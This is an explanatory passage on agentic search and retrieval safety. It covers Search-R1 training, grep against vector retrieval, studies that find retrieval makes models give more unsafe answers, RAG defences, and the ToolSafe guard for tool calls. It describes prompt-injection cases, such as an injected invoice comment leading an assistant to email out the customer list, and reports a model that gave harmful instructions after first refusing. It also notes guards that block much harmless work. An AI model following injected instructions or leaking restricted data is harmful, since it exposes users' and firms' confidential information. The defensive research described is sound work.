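For the main results, Jin and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts the probability of each token the model wrote. For one attempt, it maximizes

$\frac{1}{\sum_t I(y_t)} \sum_{t:\, I(y_t)=1} \min(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t)$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the current model, divided by its probability under the version that produced the attempt. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better or worse the attempt turned out than expected. When $A_t$ is positive, making the token more probable raises the objective, but the clip removes any further gain once the ratio passes $1+\epsilon$, which keeps each update small. The mask $I(y_t)$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens retrieved from the search engine, so the sum skips the retrieved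 ones.

Suppose the small firm trained its office assistant this way. The assistant searches the ledger, retrieves a row showing that account 117 owes £840, and answers correctly. Training should give the query some credit, because a worse one might have returned the wrong row, but the model did not choose the row's contents. Without the mask, training would also make the model more likely to write that row without searching, which comes close to teaching it to invent search results.

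Jin and colleagues say only that training on retrieved tokens can have unintended effects. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on seven question sets when those tokens were masked during training and 34.3% when they were not.

### Gains over fixed retrieval and prompted agents

Jin and colleagues trained on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, then tested on these two sets and five others. All the methods that searched used the same retriever and the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The comparison included two prompted agents, though not ReAct itself. IRCoT uses its latest reasoning as the next query, and Search-o1 searches when its reasoning calls for more information. These are the percentages of exact matches with Qwen2.5-7B:

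| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 13.4 | 18.3 | 18.1 |
| One fixed search | 34.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 |
| IRCoT | 22.4 | 13.3 | 23.9 |
| Search-o1 | 15.1 | 18.7 | 20.6 |
| Trained to reason, without search | 29.7 | 24.2 | 27.6 |
| Search-R1 | 48.0 | 43.3 | 43.1 |

Search-R1 averaged 12.7 points above the fixed search, a relative gain of about 41%. The gain was smaller with a 3-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 27.0% to 32.5%. The prompted agents did worse on average than the fixed search, so a small model does not search well merely because its prompt allows it to. Yao and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that their smaller models did badly with ReAct until they received further training.

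The comparison probably overstates what the extra searches contribute. Search-R1 had trained on two of the question sets, while the model with one fixed search had not. Even without search, training raised the average from 18.1% to 27.6%. The 2020 RAG model, which was trained on Natural Questions, scored 44.5% on that set with one search and a far smaller generator.

A later benchmark, *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026), supports this suspicion. It counted any response that contained the reference answer as correct. Under this looser rule, one fixed search scored 46.6% on Natural Questions and Search-R1 scored 48.7%. Much of the original gain on simple questions may therefore have come from learning to give a short answer that matches the reference exactly. On HotpotQA, whose questions need more than one fact, Search-R1 kept a clear lead (35.8% to 19.0%). It fell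 behind the fixed search on two other sets of multi-step questions, although Fan and colleagues had trained their own version of it with a different algorithm.

### One reward for many searches

A reward for the final answer doesn't show which searches helped. This matters especially for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an alternative to PPO that compares several attempts at the same question. If two attempts out of five succeed, every token in those two gets an advantage of about +1.2, and every token in the other three gets about −0.8. An excellent query in a failed attempt therefore becomes less likely, even if the model's only mistake was to misread the result. *ReSearch* (2025), which appeared in the same month as *Search-R1* and has a similar aim, uses GRPO.

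Jin and colleagues found that GRPO learned faster than PPO but could collapse after many training steps. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the collapse to the ratio $\rho_t$. If an update makes a good query much less probable, its ratio falls towards zero. The ratio also scales the query's effect on training, so later updates can barely make the query more probable again. Their fix adds a penalty when a token from a better-than-average attempt loses probability. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised the average score from Search-R1's 33.6% to 44.2%. Some of that gain may come from their reward, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the reference.

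### What moved, and how tool calls replaced typed commands

In basic RAG, a program decides to search before the model has written anything, whereas in Search-R1 the model decides whether to search. The model also learns to alternate thoughts and actions through training, instead of being prompted to do so. The harness still runs each search, chooses how many passages to return and limits the number of actions. It also receives every query before the search engine does, so a developer can still add a check on queries at that point.

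Search-R1's markers are text, like ReAct's typed commands. Many developers now use structured tool calls (native tool calling), which give the harness the tool's name and details as separate fields.

Reasoning between tool calls also needs less prompting than it did in 2022. Instead of writing sample thoughts, developers can often set a reasoning model's effort level. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses high effort for GPT-5.4 nano and medium for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its search agents.

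The developer must still decide how results reach the model. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inline delivery, which puts search results into the context, from file-based delivery, which saves them to disk and gives the model only a file path or a short summary. Files keep long results from filling the context, but the model needs another tool call to read them.

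### Coding agents

A coding agent works on a program's files through a command line. Suppose the firm has a small program that lists overdue invoices, and it wrongly includes invoices due today. An employee asks a coding agent to fix it:

1. The agent searches the files for "due_date" with grep, a command that prints every line containing a given text or pattern.
2. It opens the code around one match and finds that the program counts an invoice as overdue on its due date.
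3. It changes the comparison and runs the program's tests.
4. One test fails, with an error showing that some invoices have no due date.
5. The agent handles that case, runs the tests again, and they pass.
6. It adds a line to the project's notes saying that due dates can be missing.

This combines parts of all three designs. The agent retrieves text before it writes, as in RAG, but it searches the current files instead of a prepared index. It alternates reasoning with actions, as in ReAct. The tests act as an evaluator, and the note carries a lesson into later work, as in Reflexion. After the failed test, the agent continues from the edited files with the first attempt still in its context, whereas a Reflexion agent would restart.

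Searching the files directly covers the change in step 3, which an index from the night before would not include. Exact matching also suits code, because a name such as "due_date" has to be spelled the same way wherever the program uses it. Tang and colleagues consider word matching the safer choice for identifiers, proper names and pieces of code.

A coding system doesn't always need to let the model choose its own actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues cite Agentless, a simple pipeline that searches and reads files, as evidence that a fixed procedure can match full agent frameworks on software tasks.

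### Text matching against vector retrieval

Sen and colleagues compared grep with vector retrieval on 116 questions about long chat histories, such as when something happened or what a user preferred. Each question came with 39 to 66 conversations, most of them irrelevant. The researchers tested five models in four harnesses: their own, called Chronos, and three coding agents from model providers (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI). GPT-4o graded the answers. These are some of the scores, in percent:

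| Model and harness | Vector, inline | Grep, inline | Vector, via file | Grep, via file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Chronos | 81.9 | 89.7 | 75.0 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 75.9 | 93.1 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Chronos | 83.6 | 93.1 | 81.9 | 80.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 75.0 | 76.7 | 79.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Chronos | 76.7 | 83.6 | 81.9 | 83.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.0 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 37.1 |

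Grep beat vector retrieval in all ten combinations of model and harness when results were given inline, but each method won five when results were in files. Changing the harness could matter more than changing the search method. Switching Claude Opus 4.6 from grep to vector retrieval within Chronos lowered its score by 9.5 points, while moving it from Chronos to Claude Code with grep lowered it by 16.4 points.

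The study's second experiment makes these findings less certain. It varied the number of irrelevant conversations, up to the full history used in the first experiment. At that size, with grep in Claude Code, Opus scored 94.0%, compared with 76.7% in the first experiment, and Haiku scored 81.9%, compared with 55.2%. Opus did slightly better in Claude Code than in Chronos, which reverses the earlier result. Within Chronos, vector retrieval beat grep for three of the five models. The paper does not explain these differences.

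The finding about harnesses is better supported for vector retrieval, where Chronos beat Claude Code with both Claude models in both experiments, by 8.6 to 43.9 points. But Chronos has an advantage from the start, because it gives the model 15 vector results before the first tool call, even in the runs labelled grep-only. The experiments therefore show that the whole set-up affects the score, but they don't establish that grep is the better search method. Sen and colleagues limit their claim to questions like these, whose answers often appear word for word in the text.

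Subramanian, Akinfaderin and colleagues (2025), in *Keyword search is all you need*, tested documents with more varied wording. They gave an older model, Claude 3 Sonnet, command-line tools for searching PDFs. Across five document sets, the agent's correctness score averaged about 91% of a standard RAG system's. It almost matched RAG on technical papers about blockchain and language models but reached only 80% of RAG's score on a collection of personal essays, where questions and answers are less likely to share wording. On company financial reports, the agent scored higher than RAG (30.4% to 24.2%), although both scores were low.

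The strongest result for direct search comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues, who used 830 difficult research questions from the BrowseComp-Plus benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an agent using a vector index answered 69.0% correctly at a total cost of $1,440, while an agent using shell commands on the raw documents answered 80.0% correctly for $1,016. The shell agent ran in Claude Code and the vector-index agent in the benchmark's own pipeline, so the harness may account for some of the difference.

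Direct search seems to have helped the agent more with using documents than with finding them. On 176 questions, only the shell agent was right. In 142 of these, the other agent's index had returned at least one of the necessary documents, and in 59 it had returned all of them. The shell agent could look for an exact phrase inside a document, read the lines around it and combine several conditions in one command. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 61% on 100 of the questions when limited to grep and reading files, and 45% with a vector index. It made almost the same number of tool calls in both setups.

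### The case for a prepared index

Direct search gets much harder as a collection grows. Li, Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant documents to the original 100,000 and ran the Claude agent again on 100 questions. With 200,000 documents, its tool calls rose from 38.5 to 86.9 per question, its cost more than doubled and its accuracy fell by 13.6 points. With 400,000, it made 122.4 calls per question and answered only 37.5% correctly. A common word may match thousands of lines in a large collection, so the agent has to keep narrowing its search until it finds a useful document, while an index does much of this work in advance.

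A graph index takes even more preparation, because software must first read the documents and link the people, places and things they mention. A graph of the firm's documents would link Marlow Joinery to its £840 debt through account 117, so one search could return both facts.

Fan and colleagues compared five such systems with an ordinary vector index. With a single search, the best graph system for each question set beat the vector index by an average of 27.2 points on three sets of multi-step questions, but by only 0.5 points on three simpler sets. An agent that can search several times may be able to find the links itself. The average gap on multi-step questions narrowed to 21.6 points with Search-o1 and 25.6 with agents that had learned to search through reinforcement learning, but widened to 31.6 with GraphSearch, a prompted agent that breaks questions into parts.

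The comparison favours the graphs in two ways. Choosing the best of five systems for each question set raises the graphs' scores. Fan and colleagues also appear to have built the graphs from the documents supplied with the questions, while the vector index covered all of Wikipedia and so contained far more irrelevant text. Graphs cost more to build. Microsoft's GraphRAG took 1.7 hours and $13.19 per million tokens of text. The cheapest system, LinearRAG, took 0.7 hours and had no model fees.

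A developer can also train the retriever for an agent's needs. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-R*, point out that a passage can closely resemble a query and still lead the agent to a wrong answer. They therefore take a query from the middle of an attempt and have the agent finish the attempt once with each candidate passage. A passage counts as a good example if the final answer is correct and another model rates the passage as relevant. They train the retriever on these examples, retrain the agent with the new retriever, and repeat. This revives the 2020 idea of training the retriever and the language model to suit each other. Liu and colleagues report better answers with fewer searches.

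An index has a safety use as well, because it gives the developer a place to check documents before an agent reads them.

### When one search is enough

Letting the model choose its searches costs more and doesn't always improve the answers. Fan and colleagues' results with the same 7-billion-parameter model and a vector index show this clearly. The scores are in percent:

| Question set | One fixed search | Search-o1 |
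|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 38.2 |
| PopQA | 32.1 | 25.6 |
| TriviaQA | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| HotpotQA | 19.0 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.5 | 29.6 |
| MuSiQue | 21.0 | 12.6 |

The fixed search did better on four of the six sets, including two with multi-step questions. The result may change with a stronger model, since Search-o1's score on Natural Questions rose from 38.2% to 51.8% with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen.

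Each extra search also makes the user wait for another retrieval and another model call. Search-R1 used only about 1.8 rounds of searching per HotpotQA question. The Claude agent on BrowseComp-Plus made 38.5 tool calls per question, at a cost of about $1.22. That may be reasonable for a difficult research question, but not for looking up a phone number.

Tang and colleagues recommend a single pass through retrieval and generation when questions are simple and the documents are well indexed. The main weakness of a single pass is that it can't recover from a bad first query. An agent can search again, but it may stop before it has found enough. Some systems, such as Adaptive-RAG, try to get the benefits of both. Adaptive-RAG uses a classifier to decide whether a question needs no search, one search or several. If the classifier is wrong, the system may give a worse answer without any sign that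 another search would have helped.

The firm's payment reminders suit a fixed workflow because the order of the steps is known in advance. An agent would be more useful if a customer wrote to dispute "the charge we discussed in spring" because the first search might not show which invoice the customer meant.

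## Controls on retrieved documents: a safety test of eleven models

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put the same harmful questions to eleven models with and without retrieval. Most of the models gave more unsafe answers with retrieval, usually when the documents contained nothing harmful. Checking documents is therefore not enough to keep answers safe, but it can do things that safety training can't, such as keeping a confidential note from an employee who has no right to read it.

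### How the test worked

An and colleagues took 5,592 questions from existing collections of harmful requests and assumed that a model should answer none of them. The questions cover 16 categories of risk, from malware to tailored financial advice. Each model answered them in three settings:

- with no documents
- with five paragraphs from Wikipedia and an instruction to use only those
- with the same paragraphs and an instruction to use its own knowledge as well

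BM25, the word-matching formula, picked the paragraphs from a pool of about 20 million. Llama Guard 2, a model trained as a safety classifier, then labelled every answer safe or unsafe.

Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with retrieval. Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16. Telling a model to use its own knowledge as well as the documents made almost no difference, so An and colleagues used the documents-only instruction for the rest of their analysis.

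Of the other three models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet was both capable and safe. Zephyr was already so unsafe that adding documents hardly changed its rate of unsafe answers. Gemma-7B looked safe mainly because it was bad at using documents. When An and colleagues gave it paragraphs containing the answers to harmless questions, it still refused 22.2% of the questions, while no other model refused more than 4.7%.

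### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An and colleagues also had two models judge the retrieved paragraphs. They counted a set of five as unsafe if both judges objected to at least one paragraph, which happened for 5.3% of the questions. These are the percentages of unsafe answers for six of the models:

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
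| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B (v0.3) | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |

Unsafe documents were far more likely to lead to unsafe answers, but they were rare, so about 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came from safe documents. Even a perfect filter for harmful documents would have lowered the model's overall rate of unsafe answers only from 9.2% to about 8%.

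An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found that in some, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, such as turning a paragraph about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others, it added harmful material from its own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents.

An and colleagues tested how well models follow that instruction by giving them ordinary questions with five random paragraphs. A model that used only its documents would have got every question wrong, but Phi-3 Medium answered 28.8% correctly and Llama-2-70B answered 21.1%. This can't fully explain why retrieval made some models much less safe, because Llama-3-8B was one of them and answered only 0.3% of these questions.

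The likely cause is that safety training mostly teaches models to refuse harmful requests that come without documents. A request to answer from five paragraphs looks like a different task, and An and colleagues suspect that a relevant document makes the topic seem acceptable. A single document was enough to change some models' behaviour, and adding more tended to make it worse. An and colleagues recommend including retrieval tasks in safety training for models that developers intend to use for retrieval.

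Testing models without documents can help a developer choose between them, because the safest models without retrieval were mostly also the safest with it. However, such tests do not show how often the finished system will give unsafe answers, and they can overstate a particular risk. Adversarial prompts that got past Llama-3-8B's refusals without retrieval mostly failed once the model had documents.

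### A follow-up with controlled documents

The first study could not control what the search returned. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, therefore chose the documents themselves. They used 346 harmful questions with answers in Wikipedia and tested five small open-weight models. Some documents contained the answer, some covered the same topic without answering the question, and others were random articles on harmless subjects. The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question, in percent:

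| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Documents containing the answer made every model much more likely to give it. These were ordinary Wikipedia articles, so checking a collection for tampering would not have removed them.

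The effect of safe documents was less consistent. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also had three safety classifiers vote on whether each answer was harmful. When the documents covered the topic but lacked the answer, three models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. The rate rose slightly for Phi-4 and clearly for Qwen. In one case, Qwen refused a question without documents, but when given them, it noted that they lacked the information and then gave harmful instructions.

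The two studies' results differ partly because they define a safe document differently. The first study counted the GPS paragraph as safe although it contained facts that the model could misuse, whereas the follow-up excluded the document with the answer. The studies also used different models and questions. Together, the results suggest that harmless documents make some models less safe, but not all. Neither study tested the leading models of 2026.

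The models gave the fewest harmful answers when they received random documents, so a longer context alone did not cause the problem. But when they refused here, they often cited missing information rather than the harm in the request. Such refusals offer little protection, because a model may well answer once someone adds the right document.

### Admission to the index

Checks can be placed at several other points in the pipeline. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) identifies two trust boundaries, where text from a less trusted source enters a more trusted part of the system. Documents cross the first when they enter the collection, and retrieved passages cross the second when they enter the prompt.

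Much of the evidence on these checks comes from their own developers. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 papers on defences for retrieval systems, 108 of which reported an improvement. Only 11 allowed an attacker to ask several questions and adapt them to the system's replies. The checks' success rates below are therefore probably higher than they would be against a determined attacker.

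Suppose the small firm's collection contains invoices, customer emails and a confidential note by the finance director about Marlow Joinery's cash problems. Before adding a document, the firm can check who supplied it and whether it belongs there. This is the best chance to stop a tampered document, one that someone has added or altered to change the system's answers, because once it is in the index it can affect every employee whose search finds it. Nouyep and colleagues found that the threats described in the research concentrate at the stage when documents are added.

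Automated filters look for documents with unusual wording or vectors. In a test against fixed attacks, one guardrail reviewed by Liu and colleagues caught every attack and raised false alarms 1.5% of the time. But a different detector missed up to about 96% of tampered documents when attackers knew how it worked. Such filters also can't detect a wrong due date in an ordinary-looking invoice. The firm could catch that error by comparing the invoice with its accounts database.

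A system that checks documents before adding them to its index also needs a procedure for removing them. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which deleted documents left their vectors in the index. An attacker with access to those vectors could recover some of the text until someone rebuilt the index.

### Source labels

A source label records where a document came from, which version it is and who may read it. If an answer is wrong, the label helps the firm find and withdraw the document. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI systems, recommends logging each search query with the identity of the user or agent, the sources and versions returned, and the reason for allowing, denying or redacting each one.

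A label doesn't show that a document is true. An invoice from the firm's own accounts software may contain a comment that a customer typed, and a file keeps its trusted label if someone alters it through an authorised account. Labels can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues cite work by Thornton in which defences for a graph-based retrieval system remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were randomly corrupted. Such errors matter most when labels determine who can read a document.

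### Access rights

An employee asks the assistant why Marlow's invoice is still unpaid. The director's note is probably the most relevant document, so a search based on relevance alone would return it first. The employee is not allowed to read the note, but the model could summarise it in its answer.

The harness can prevent this by passing the employee's identity to the search, which then considers only documents the employee may open. Liu and colleagues report that when Budigi and Sirigiri enforced such rules inside the database in an experiment, leaks of one customer's data to another fell from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries.

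Some systems search first and check permissions afterwards. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026) describes a design that ranks the passages, then drops any that the user is not cleared to see before the model reads them. This can protect restricted text if the filter works every time, but the text has already left the database by then. In tests by Namboothiri that Liu and colleagues cite, a search-then-filter system exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of basic queries. Filtering late can also make answers worse. If two of the top five passages are forbidden, the model gets only three, even if the sixth and seventh were permitted and useful.

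Asking a model to apply the access rules is less reliable than using code. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested models that turn questions into database queries, and found that those that leaked less tended to refuse too much. ARBITER, a filter that uses AI to judge what a role may see, scored 0.89 on a measure combining missed and mistaken blocks, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) proposes a gate that applies a written policy to the user's role and relationship to the data. The gate never reads the user's request, so clever wording can't make it release a document.

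Checking only the permissions of the person who asks can still expose information to someone else. Suppose the director, who may read the note, asks the assistant to draft a reminder to Marlow. The model could mention Marlow's cash problems in the email. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) argue that everyone involved in an exchange, including the recipient of a draft, must have the right to see any content the model uses. Under this rule, the search would leave out the note and return Marlow's own invoice, which is enough for a reminder. The rule would be too strict for some tasks, such as using internal sales records to write a public summary.

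Access rights depend on the people involved and don't account for instructions to the model inside a passage. An email from Marlow that the employee is allowed to read could contain a prompt injection, and the model might then use the employee's access to look up other records. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, could have exposed emails, spreadsheets and chats, according to Fortune (2025). SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft rated the flaw critical in its advisory and told customers it had fixed the problem on its servers.

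### Filtering passages before the model reads them

After the search, the harness can inspect the few retrieved passages more closely than it could the whole collection. It can drop irrelevant ones, remove personal details or look for instructions aimed at the model. It can also compare the passages, since one tampered invoice may contradict the rest. But this comparison fails if several tampered passages agree. In a test by Yu and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, such coordinated passages got past 70.3% of audits by a group of models.

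Another defence has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers, so one bad passage has limited influence. Some versions have a mathematical guarantee, provided the number of tampered passages stays below a set limit. However, like the 2020 RAG design, this defence can miss an answer that depends on facts from two passages.

Removing sensitive details can make retrieval less useful without stopping every leak. Liu and colleagues cite a method by Zhu and colleagues that replaces identifying details. The method reduced the share of relevant passages found by up to 35% and still left leakage rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on company emails. In the firm's case, a filter could safely remove bank details from an invoice, but the firm could not address the reminder if the filter also removed the customer's name.

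A filter for harmful content also can't predict how the model will use a harmless passage. The police had a legitimate use for GPS trackers, and a filter that blocked every passage that could be misused would remove much of an encyclopedia.

### Marking passages as data

The harness can put retrieved passages between markers and tell the model to treat the marked text as information, not as instructions. This adds almost no overhead and may stop a model from following a stray command in an email, but the model can still fail to follow this instruction, as it can any other in its context.

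In the experiments by An and colleagues, models told to use only the documents still drew on their own knowledge, and their rate of unsafe answers was almost the same as when they were allowed to use it. The experiments did not test markers against prompt injection, but they show that a similar instruction can have little effect. A developer who needs a firm separation between data and instructions has to build it into the program around the model.

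### Checking the answer and its citations

A final check can catch harmful answers wherever the content came from, including the model's own knowledge, so it is the most direct response to the problem An and colleagues found. Its weakness is that safety classifiers differ in what they flag as harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser compared three of them on the same answers. On questions about fraud and scams, WildGuard flagged 16.2% of answers and ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%, probably because none of ShieldGemma's four policies covers fraud specifically. On questions about chemical weapons, ShieldGemma flagged the most of the three, at 33.0%. Developers therefore have to choose a classifier that covers their product's risks, or combine several.

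Output checks can also look for confidential text, but a model can reveal a fact without copying the sentence that contains it. Liu and colleagues tested this on 192 documents with a guard that deletes short runs of text matching a protected source. The guard reduced copying of longer passages to zero, but an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them to the replies still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B. In the firm's case, such a guard would block a quotation from the director's note but might let through a paraphrase saying that Marlow is short of cash.

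Citations make errors easier to find. If the assistant writes that Marlow owes £840 and cites an invoice, ordinary code can confirm that the search returned that invoice and that the invoice contains the amount. A second model can check claims that are harder to match, such as an explanation of why a payment is late. Neither check shows that the invoice itself is right, and a tampered invoice could support a false answer, so citation checks complement admission checks but can't replace them.

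### Agents that search live files or the web

An agent that searches live files has no index, so it has no admission step. The search tool may be the first program to inspect text that someone changed a minute earlier, so the developer has to put the access rules and filters in that tool.

If the firm's assistant runs grep from an account that can open every folder, a search for "Marlow" will return lines from the director's note. The harness can run each search with the permissions of the employee who asked, so that the operating system blocks access to the note. For databases, *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on which customers, business areas and fields a user may see. The checks should run outside the model and before the query, so that nothing the model writes can widen the user's access. They should also run before the assistant lists possible matches, since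 the names may be confidential.

Repeated searches make leaks harder to control. The attacker in the experiment by Liu and colleagues recovered almost half of the hidden facts with only three questions, and a research agent may make dozens of searches for one task. A filter that examines each result separately could miss a confidential fact that the agent pieces together from several. The harness can limit the number of searches or record what the agent has read, but a low limit would also stop some legitimate work.

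Access rights offer little protection on the web, because anyone can read most pages and strangers wrote many of them. The search tool can restrict the agent to approved sites and scan each page before returning it. An approved site may still carry public comments, and a safe page may later change, so the scan has to run on every visit, while the user waits. It is also no better than an admission filter at recognising a plausible falsehood.

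## ToolSafe: checking the reasoning and each tool call before it runs

A ReAct agent writes each tool call as text, so the harness can pause before running it. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses this pause to have a second model, the guard, check the agent's reasoning and proposed tool call. If the guard flags a problem, the agent receives an explanation and can try something else.

In ToolSafe's tests, the guard stopped most attacks, and agents finished somewhat more of their legitimate tasks with it than without it. But tests by other teams suggest that such guards can block a lot of harmless work and miss harm that depends on the wider situation. A developer therefore also needs limits that still apply when the guard is wrong, such as an email tool that can only send to customers.

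### What the guard receives and returns

Mou and colleagues studied records of unsafe tool calls and sorted them by cause and form. The cause is either a harmful request from the user or a prompt injection in something the agent has read. The form is either a tool that is harmful in itself or an ordinary tool given harmful details. For example, the small firm's office assistant routinely emails Marlow Joinery, but sending Marlow the full customer list would be a harmful use of the same email tool.

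The guard, called TS-Guard, is a function:

$(r_t, h_t, v_t, y_t) = f_{\text{guard}}(a_t, H_t, u, T)$

Here $u$ is the user's request, $H_t$ is the history of actions and observations before step $t$, $a_t$ is the proposed action together with the agent's reasoning, and $T$ describes the available tools. The guard first writes a short analysis, $r_t$, and then outputs three verdicts: whether the user's request is harmful ($h_t$), whether the proposed action is linked to an attack by someone else ($v_t$), and how unsafe the action is ($y_t$, which is 0 for safe, 0.5 for controversial and 1 for unsafe).

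Suppose the assistant follows an injected comment on Marlow's invoice and proposes an email containing the customer list. A good guard would label the employee's request harmless, attribute the list's inclusion to the comment, and label the tool call unsafe.

### How the guard learned

Mou and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and 2,193 labelled tool calls. They trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that some search agents also use. For each tool call, the model wrote 16 responses, and each response earned a reward:

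$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left([\hat{h} \neq h] + [\hat{v} \neq v] + [\hat{y} \neq y]\right)$

Each bracket is 1 if the guard's verdict differs from the label and 0 if it matches. A response that misses the link to an attack but gets the other two verdicts right receives two thirds of the full reward. Training on all three verdicts produced a more accurate guard, with fewer false alarms, than training on the safety rating alone. The reward does not grade the written analysis, so a response with a poor explanation can still receive the full reward.

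One test used 1,220 tool calls from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. TS-Guard caught 89.5% of the unsafe calls and wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, with the same prompt, caught every unsafe call but also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. Llama Guard 3, built to check chat messages, caught only 21.9% of the unsafe calls.

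These figures count the middle rating, "controversial", as an alarm. If the harness reacts only to "unsafe", TS-Guard catches just 52.8% of the unsafe calls.

### Feedback instead of a stopped run

The guard works inside a modified ReAct loop called TS-Flow:

1. The agent writes a thought and a tool call.
2. The harness sends both to the guard, with the history so far.
3. If the guard finds the call safe, the harness runs it and returns the result.
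4. If not, the harness adds the guard's analysis to the agent's context, and the agent proposes something else.

The agent receives the analysis as another observation. In the invoice task, the analysis would show that the request for the customer list came from a comment, not from the employee. The agent could then send Marlow an ordinary reminder.

Some earlier systems, such as LlamaFirewall, end the run when they detect an attack. Mou and colleagues put TS-Guard into both designs, so stopping can be compared with feedback. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of harmless tasks that the agents completed. ASB is the Agent Security Bench, used here with instructions planted in tool results.

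| Agent and test | Attacks: no guard | Attacks: stop | Attacks: feedback | Tasks: no guard | Tasks: stop | Tasks: feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 26.9 | 20.8 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4o, ASB | 80.0 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 48.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 42.6 | 36.5 | 42.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB | 86.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 58.1 |

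Feedback let through slightly more attacks than stopping did, but the agents completed more of their tasks. The largest gain was for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where the unguarded agent often pursued the attacker's goal instead of the user's. With feedback, GPT-4o also needed an average of 3.8 steps instead of 6.4.

According to the paper's abstract, harmful calls fell by an average of 65% and completed tasks rose by about 10%. Across the tests, including a further ASB test in which the planted instruction is part of the user's own request, attack success fell by an average of 65 percentage points and task completion rose by an average of only about 7 points.

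Much of the protection comes from the explanation. When Qwen2.5-14B received only the safety rating, 26.0% of the ASB attacks succeeded, compared with 7.0% when it received the full analysis. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not fully take the feedback into account, so the model may not choose a better call even after the harness refuses to run a bad one.

Each check took 1.36 seconds, which added up to about five seconds for an average GPT-4o task on AgentDojo. The feedback also lengthened the agent's input by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen. The shorter attempts would offset some of this delay. A few seconds hardly matter for a payment reminder, but an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls would spend several minutes on checks.

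### Conflicting results from other teams

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* tests ToolSafe with different agents and reports that it blocks far too much. The paper proposes another guard, Tri-Guard, which chooses between three decisions. "Proceed" runs the call, "refuse" ends the task, and "update" asks the agent to remove the harmful part and keep the rest. The agent gets up to three attempts at a revision before the harness ends the run. These are the results on ASB with instructions planted in tool results, in percent:

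| Agent | Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 99.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | ToolSafe | 10.2 | 16.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Tri-Guard | 6.1 | 61.6 | 13.9 |
| Kimi 2.5 | None | 60.2 | 57.7 | 3.4 |
| Kimi 2.5 | ToolSafe | 2.9 | 10.1 | 40.9 |
| Kimi 2.5 | Tri-Guard | 7.7 | 75.1 | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 88.7 | 36.4 | 7.5 |
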